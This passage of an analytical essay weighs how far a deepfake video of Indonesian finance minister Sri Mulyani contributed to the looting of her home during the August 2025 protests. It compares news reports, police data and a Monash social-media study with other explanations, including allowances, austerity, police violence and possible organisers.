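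DPR members were getting a housing allowance of Rp50 million (about US$3,000) a month. *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials' homes as unrest escalates* (Suhenda, 2025) called it the main trigger of the protests. On 28 August, a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed Affan, a 21-year-old motorcycle taxi driver, during a protest in central Jakarta. He was delivering food nearby, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne site. Much of the anger then turned on the police. Crowds burned police stations and local parliament buildings in several cities, where at least nine more people died, according to *People Versus Power in Indonesia* (Jaffrey, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment.

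### The looting of Sri Mulyani's house

On the afternoon of Saturday 30 August, hundreds of people broke into the home of Ahmad Sahroni, a DPR member who had called people demanding the DPR's dissolution "the dumbest people in the world". Later that day, Suhenda reported, social media users began sharing the addresses of three more members: Surya Utama (known as Uya Kuya), a former television host; Eko Hendro Purnomo (Eko Patrio), a comedian; and Nafa Urbach, a former musician. Crowds looted Uya's and Eko's houses that evening. Early on Sunday, looters struck in Bintaro, a wealthy area just outside Jakarta where Nafa and Sri Mulyani had homes.

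A security guard at the minister's house said the first wave of looters came at about 1 a.m. and the second at about 3 a.m., according to Republika's *Eyewitness Horror Story* (2025). In AFP's *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025), a neighbour described dozens of motorcycles carrying two or three people each, then a group of around 150. The looters took televisions, paintings, clothes, jewellery and kitchenware. Sri Mulyani was not at home.

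Accounts differ on how well guarded the house was. Siwi and Kurniawan (2025) wrote in *Indonesian finance minister, lawmakers' homes ransacked as unrest in Jakarta escalates* that the crowd overpowered soldiers guarding the estate. An eyewitness told Republika that the estate had only its security staff and one soldier, who could do little more than plead with the crowd not to burn houses down.

The looters did not mention a political motive in their recorded remarks. *Mobs Loot Private House of Minister Sri Mulyani in Bintaro* (Erik PP, 2025) describes TikTok clips in which one looter says "Steady looting tonight", where "steady" is probably a clumsy translation of *mantap*, slang for "great", and another says he got some jewellery. *Police arrest two suspects in looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (Baihaqi and Andriyanto, 2025) reports that two arrested young men said they had only found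 toys and kitchenware near the house, but an officer then spotted them in viral footage of the crowd. People filming themselves with stolen goods or explaining themselves to police had little reason to discuss teachers' pay, so their silence about it is weak evidence that the video did not influence them.

By 9 September, Sri Mulyani had also not spoken directly in public about how her house became a target, according to The Jakarta Post's *Please respect my privacy Sri Mulyani bids farewell as finance minister* (2025). On 1 September she apologised on Instagram for "many shortcomings" and promised to improve, ANTARA reported. She added that she had sworn to uphold the constitution and the laws, and that this was not a matter of personal preference. Her statement sounds more like an answer to people angry about government policy than to people who believed a fake quotation, but she had already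 denied the quotation and may have seen no need to do so again. Two days later she wrote that the looters had behaved as if they were "having a feast", according to Fajri.

### Why she left office

The Associated Press (2025) reported that Prabowo replaced five ministers, including Sri Mulyani, on 8 September. The state secretary, Prasetyo Hadi, said she had "neither resigned nor was she removed" and that the president had decided on a change after an evaluation.

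One explanation is that she wanted to go. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Farewell Bu Ani* (2025) says she twice offered to resign after the attack and that Prabowo reportedly refused because a sudden departure might have made the unrest worse. He also had the markets to consider. Tempo's *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) reports that foreign investors sold a net Rp2.15 trillion of Indonesian shares on 1 September, when traders had heard that she wanted to leave.

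The Diplomat (2025) considered a clash with the president over spending the most likely reason for Sri Mulyani's departure. She was a fiscal conservative serving a president with expensive plans, above all the free-meals programme, which she had funded by cutting other spending. The two explanations are compatible, since a minister already at odds with the president has less reason to stay once looters have emptied her house. Neither involves the video directly, so if the video contributed to her departure, it most likely did so by helping to send the looters to Bintaro.

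### Why looters chose her house

The choice of houses is the best argument that the video mattered. The protests had started over DPR members' pay, and Sri Mulyani was the only one of the five people in the table below who did not sit in the DPR. The other four had recently said or done something that people took as contempt for the public. A clip that appeared to show her calling teachers a burden would have put her in the same category.

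| Owner | What had angered people | Address shared or call to loot reported | Looting suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Sahroni | "Dumbest people" remark | Call to loot | 12 |
| Uya Kuya | Dancing at parliament; a falsely captioned clip | Both | 11 |
| Eko Patrio | Dancing at parliament | Both | 7 |
| Nafa Urbach | Defence of the housing allowance | Address | 8 |
| Sri Mulyani | Remarks on teachers' pay; the video; taxes and budget cuts | Neither | 14 |

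The numbers of suspects come from the Indonesian National Police's *Police Reveals the Suspects of Govt. Officials House Looting* (2025), which reports a 24 September announcement and gives no motives. According to VOI, the calls to loot came from a 39-year-old TikTok user, one of seven people police arrested for incitement. This user named Sahroni, Eko, Uya and the DPR's speaker, Puan Maharani, but not Sri Mulyani.

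Tuhu Nugraha, a digital business consultant, makes the strongest claim for the video's influence in his Modern Diplomacy essay. He recalls that people named potential targets on social media that night, amid WhatsApp rumours and urgent television reports, and that "infiltrators" among the protesters went after Sri Mulyani as well as DPR members. He also writes that the media identified the video as a deepfake only after the looting, but Tempo had published her denial on the evening of 19 August. This mistake undermines his account, which depends on the public having had no chance to learn the truth before the looting. Some looters may well have missed the denial, but that is a different claim, and he gives no evidence for it.

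Suhenda was more cautious. He cited both the minister's real question about who should pay teachers and the viral videos to explain the backlash against her, but did not say which had angered people more. Her comparison of taxes to alms could also have made her look out of touch. The choice of houses therefore fits equally well whether the video or her real statements made her a target.

### The government's warnings about hoaxes

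The government was already linking disinformation to protest before the looting. According to Devdiscourse's *Indonesia Cracks Down on Social Media Disinformation*, Angga, the deputy communications minister, summoned TikTok and Meta and said that disinformation was setting off public outrage and protests against the government. The teacher video was one of his examples.

Angga said this the day before Affan died and three days before the first house was looted, so he could only have been referring to the early protests over the DPR. The video is a weaker explanation for these protests than for the rest of the unrest, because the students were objecting to a real allowance, which the DPR's leaders later agreed to revoke. A government facing protests also has a reason to blame false information, because that makes the protesters look misled. Jaffrey notes that Prabowo has long portrayed mass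 protests as foreign-backed attempts to destabilise the country.

Angga was right that there was a lot of false material about the protests. The 28 August bulletin from his own ministry, Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital, lists five hoaxes, four of them about the protests or the grievances behind them. One was an AI-made video of an army officer in front of the finance ministry, rejecting higher taxes and the DPR allowance. Tempo found a small "army-Ai" label in the picture, and a detection tool rated the video 98.6 percent likely to be AI-made. The other three used ordinary footage with false descriptions. One showed a clash in the Central Javanese district of Pati on 13 August but was described as an attack on protesters outside the DPR. Another showed Prabowo visiting a primary school in May but was described as a meeting with student demonstrators.

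A year later, Aris Marsudiyanto, who heads the presidential agency Bappisus, warned that deepfakes and manipulated posts could incite unrest ahead of demonstrations planned for August 2026, according to OECD's *Indonesian Official Warns of AI-Driven Deepfake Misinformation Ahead of August Demonstrations* (2026). The warning shows that the government still worried about deepfakes, but it adds no evidence about what happened in 2025.

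### Allowances, taxes and police violence

Several of the fullest explanations of the protests leave out the video. Jaffrey starts with the economy. Growth had slipped below 5 percent for the first time since the pandemic, tens of thousands of workers had lost their jobs, and spending cuts to fund free meals had hurt local economies that depend on public money. These problems brought more people into the protests, including motorcycle taxi drivers. Greater Jakarta has more than a million of these drivers, and they already had networks for organising, with common waiting areas, uniforms and smartphones.

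She argues that these people took to the streets because parliament offered them little, since parties in Indonesia tend to join the winning president's coalition after an election, and Prabowo's controlled just over 80 percent of the seats. She calls police repression and impunity the "most immediate driver" of the protests. After Affan's death, the violence spread to more cities and began to target police stations, which fits this account well.

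Under this explanation, people also had a reason to be angry with Sri Mulyani. Jaffrey identifies her as the minister leading the austerity measures. Indonesia at Melbourne says looters targeted her because of her proposals to raise taxes. That does not quite describe her policy. The government wanted 13.5 percent more tax revenue in 2026, a target she called "quite high and ambitious", but she said on 15 August that there would be no new rates, according to Fajri. People may still have blamed her for higher taxes. Property tax had gone up in 104 regions, and families with bigger bills might not have distinguished the local governments that set it from the national government.

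Tempo's editorial also blames layoffs, falling purchasing power and poor fiscal management. Neither the editorial nor Jaffrey mentions the video, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because both were explaining a national crisis in which the looting of one minister's house was a small part. Neither Tempo nor Jaffrey interviewed looters about why they went there.

Sri Mulyani's house may also have been a convenient target. Looters hit Nafa's home in Bintaro at around the same time, and social media users had shared Nafa's address the evening before. Ainur Rohmah wrote in Asia Sentinel on 31 August that the crowds turned to Sri Mulyani after raiding the homes of several lawmakers. If some of the people who went to Nafa's home then moved on to that of the best-known minister in the neighbourhood, they would not have needed a grievance about teachers. But nobody has shown that the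 same people attacked both houses.

Somebody may also have organised the attack. Residents and guards said that the crowd came in waves and seemed to act on signals, according to Investortrust's *Looting at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani’s Home Reveals Coordinated Pattern* (2025), and witnesses told Republika that some looters carried sharp weapons and drones. Indonesia at Melbourne suspects that factions of the political elite orchestrated or exploited the wider violence, mainly because soldiers did so little to stop it. The army denied that its officers had incited violence, Jaffrey reports. The two waves, two hours apart, could also have formed because people saw the first looters' videos and set out to join them. If there were organisers, their reasons for choosing the house would matter more than what the crowd believed, and they might have used the deepfake only to recruit people.

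### Idris and the Monash data

Ika Idris, the Monash researcher, takes a position between these two. She argues in her article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that the video worked because it fitted grievances people already had. She relies on the psychologist Serge Moscovici's theory of social representations, in which people first "anchor" a new claim in a familiar story, here one about elites who look down on ordinary people. They then "objectify" it by turning a vague feeling, such as the sense that teachers are undervalued, into a concrete image they can share. Whether the clip is genuine then seems less important to them.

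In her account, Affan's death was a real event that confirmed the same story. She does not think such stories are enough to mobilise people, and credits the mobilisation to groups such as students, gig workers, labour organisers and educators' networks, who made the same demands before and after the video.

This account is more convincing than one in which a single fake video set off a riot, and it explains why people stayed angry after the denial. But it makes the video's own effect hard to isolate, because the better the clip fitted what people already believed, the more likely they would have been just as angry without it.

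Her team's data are not enough to determine whether the video helped to inflame the unrest. The researchers analysed 13,780 original posts from nearly 10 million conversations on social and news media. Anger was the most common emotion in the polarising texts, at 47.3 percent, and it peaked on 28–30 August. About a third of posts were toxic at the height of the protests. Later, as people shared a list of demands known as "17+8", more posts expressed joy and trust.

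These figures measure the debate about the protests as a whole. The peak began on the day Affan died, nine days after the denial, and the two hashtags that Idris singles out as hostile to institutions called for dissolving the DPR and accused the police of killing people. The most common emoji was a police siren, which people used mainly to warn that Prabowo had authorised the police and military to discipline citizens. This suggests that the police and the DPR dominated the conversation when anger was highest. It does not rule out that the video influenced a smaller number of people, including some who went to Bintaro.

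### Uya Kuya's dance

The second hoax in Idris's article was made without AI, by reposting an old clip of Uya Kuya dancing with a caption that implied he was mocking the idea that Rp3 million a day was a small sum. The caption linked the clip to the dispute over DPR allowances, although the dance had nothing to do with them. Uya publicly called the video a hoax, as Sri Mulyani did with hers.

As with Sri Mulyani, a real event made the fake more believable. Uya and Eko had danced at the parliamentary session on 15 August, and real videos of it had already angered people. Siwi and Kurniawan attribute the anger at Uya to those videos and do not mention the false caption. On the night of the looting, Uya apologised "from the bottom of my heart", but a crowd forced its way into his home.

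His case weakens the idea that deepfake technology made Sri Mulyani a target. A caption that anyone could type in a minute preceded the same outcome, and Eko and Nafa lost their belongings after things they had actually done, with no fabrication involved. All five had a reputation for disdain, which could come from a true statement, a false caption or a synthetic voice.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

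On present evidence, the video is unlikely to have started the protests. It may have been one of several reasons looters went to Sri Mulyani's house, and better evidence on that probably exists.

If several of the 14 suspects brought up teachers in police interviews or court testimony, that would support the claim that her words, real or fake, made her a target. It would count against the claim if they talked about taxes or said they had followed the crowd from Nafa's house. The trials might not produce this evidence, because a court can convict someone of theft without finding out why they chose a particular house.

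Posts from the night of 30 August could be more useful. If people shared Sri Mulyani's address, the accompanying text might show what they held against her. The Monash team could search its collection for posts about her and count them by day and subject. If mentions of the teacher video faded after 20 August and never returned, the video probably had little to do with the looting. A surge in mentions on 30 August, before the first wave reached her house, would suggest that it played a part.

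The video's effect would still be difficult to separate from that of the ITB speech, because both were about teachers. A post containing the word "burden" could be a response to either, since critics of her real remarks also used the word. Researchers would have to ask people whether they had seen the video and believed it.
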